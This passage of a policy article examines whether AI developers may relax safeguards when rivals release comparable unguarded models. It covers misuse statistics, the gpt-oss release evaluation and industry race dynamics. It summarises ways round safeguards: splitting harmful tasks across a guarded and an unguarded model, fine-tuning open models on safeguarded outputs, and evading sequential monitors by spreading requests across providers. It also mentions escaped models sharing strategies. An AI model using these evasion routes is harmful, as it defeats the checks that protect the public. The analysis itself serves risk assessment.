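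The errors can add up across the three steps. If a company were 80% likely to be right at each step, and the errors were independent, it would be right at all three only 51% of the time. Commercial pressure could make this worse, because a company that wants to launch has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards.

### Would blocked attackers switch?

Even if the company gets the first two steps right, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. An attacker may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one, and someone used to accessing models through a website may be unable to set up an open-weight model, which can require expensive hardware.

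In the example with 100 attackers, suppose that three-quarters of the 95 who are blocked know about the rival and that 80% of those manage to switch. Those 57 people, plus the five the safeguards missed, make 62 attackers who get full help. They would cause 0.062 disasters on average, so the safeguards prevent 38% of the expected harm even though an equally capable, unprotected model is available.

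The remaining condition is no complementarity, meaning attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold. They cite an experiment from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) in which attackers split a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that does not.

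For example, the researchers produced code with a security flaw by asking the capable model for ordinary, secure code and then having the weaker model add the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. In another version, the weaker model came up with harmless questions for the capable one, then used the answers to write a hacking script. In both versions, the capable model only had to produce output that looked harmless.

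Jones and colleagues combined a strong, guarded model with a weak, unguarded one, whereas the competitor clauses concern two equally capable models. Two equally capable models may complement each other less, unless one is better at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them. The experiment partly supports the case for relaxing safeguards, because it shows that refusals stop less misuse than they appear to. But it undermines any ranking based on testing each model alone, since a model's contribution to risk depends on what else attackers can use.

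In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models with safeguards harmless chemistry questions and trained open-weight models on the answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. More capable frontier models produced larger gains, so a better closed model can make existing open models more dangerous even if its own safeguards hold.

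*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts worked 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. A monitor that looked at the whole sequence of requests stopped 93% of such attacks. A company that dropped this monitoring because a rival lacked it would lose a safeguard that catches attacks that the model fails to refuse. However, the monitor covers only requests sent to that company, so an attacker who spreads the parts across several providers would be harder to catch.

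### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about switching applies only to people who are looking for a dangerous model, not to users harmed by accident. Suppose that two companies have 100 million users each, and that each year a model gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million without safeguards and to one in 10 million with them. If only the rival lacks safeguards, its users suffer 100 such incidents a year and the careful company's users suffer 10. If the careful company removes its safeguards too, its own users also suffer 100, and the total rises from 110 to 200.

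When two models pose an equal risk of loss of control, the second can still add to the total risk. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster by escaping human control, and the two chances are independent. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone. Ten such models would bring the total to about 9.6%.

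The 1.99% total assumes that the two models fail independently, and the true total could be lower or higher. If both models had the same hidden flaw and failed in exactly the same circumstances, the total would stay at 1%. It would also stay near 1% if the risk depended only on how much people used AI and the second model merely took over half of the first one's work. But Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse, which would push the total above 1.99%. To call its model's added risk negligible, a developer has to show that the two models would fail together, which similar capability scores do not establish.

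### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it checked the larger model against its High threshold and also compared it with models people could already download, to assess how much the release would add.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag tasks.

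Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both areas. The team also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b without such retraining. The team concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

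OpenAI gave the existing models less help than its own, which makes its conclusion more conservative. If testers had retrained R1 or Kimi K2 in the same way, those models might have matched or beaten gpt-oss. But models with similar scores can differ in how easily attackers can use them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while R1 has 671 billion parameters and normally needs several. By making a capable model cheaper to run, OpenAI may have made one available to people who could not have used the existing ones.

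Like most capability tests, the comparison leaves out the practical work of building a weapon. OpenAI also designed the tests itself and wanted to release the model. Because gpt-oss was below High, OpenAI did not need its competitor clause. The case shows how a ranking can inform a release decision, but not how OpenAI would compare two High models or decide which safeguards to drop.

### If every developer makes the same argument

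A competitor clause can be reasonable for one company and still lead to a bad result when many use it. Suppose attackers spread themselves evenly over five companies, each of which blocks 99% of attacks. If one company lowers its protection to 50%, the industry blocks about 89%. If the other four then lower theirs to 51%, the industry blocks only about 51%. All four still meet the condition in OpenAI's clause, because their safeguards remain slightly more protective than the rival's.

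Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and distinguish it from a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk builds up through many small steps. If ten companies each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, each can call its own increase small, but together they add a full percentage point. OpenAI's clause ought to prevent this because it refers to overall risk. But if each company measures overall risk just before its own decision, its baseline will already include everyone else's increases. The Frontier Model Forum has warned about the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

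Williams and colleagues compare this situation to that of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the other four provided no protection. If four of the five owners had provided protection, the worker would have been safe. Some courts hold every owner liable in such cases, and a similar rule might apply to AI developers. A company that had introduced a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

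### Should a developer ignore its rivals?

Ignoring the alternatives altogether would also be a mistake, because marginal risk is often easier to estimate than absolute risk. Some unknowns cancel out, as they do when an analyst ranks two models. In the example with 100 attackers, the safeguards prevent 38% of the expected disasters whether each attacker's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the company can estimate that share without knowing the chance. But OpenAI's condition still requires a rough estimate of absolute risk, because the company cannot otherwise judge whether 38% is a "meaningful" amount of harm.

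Some safeguards also burden users without much benefit once an alternative is available. If attackers can search for software flaws with a downloaded model, blocking the same searches in a closed model may mainly hinder people trying to fix those flaws. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, The Next Web reports, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

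A developer can take rival models into account without weakening every safeguard in a risk area. For example, if its own tests show that an open-weight model already answers certain questions well, it might stop refusing those questions but continue to monitor accounts, protect its model's weights and guard against loss of control. The rival's model makes the refusals less useful, but it does not make the other protections unnecessary. The developer could also compare the risk after each change with the risk at a fixed earlier date, so that small increases remain visible.

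Common standards would reduce the pressure to match a careless rival. OpenAI says it accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, now want every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed capability limit, so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
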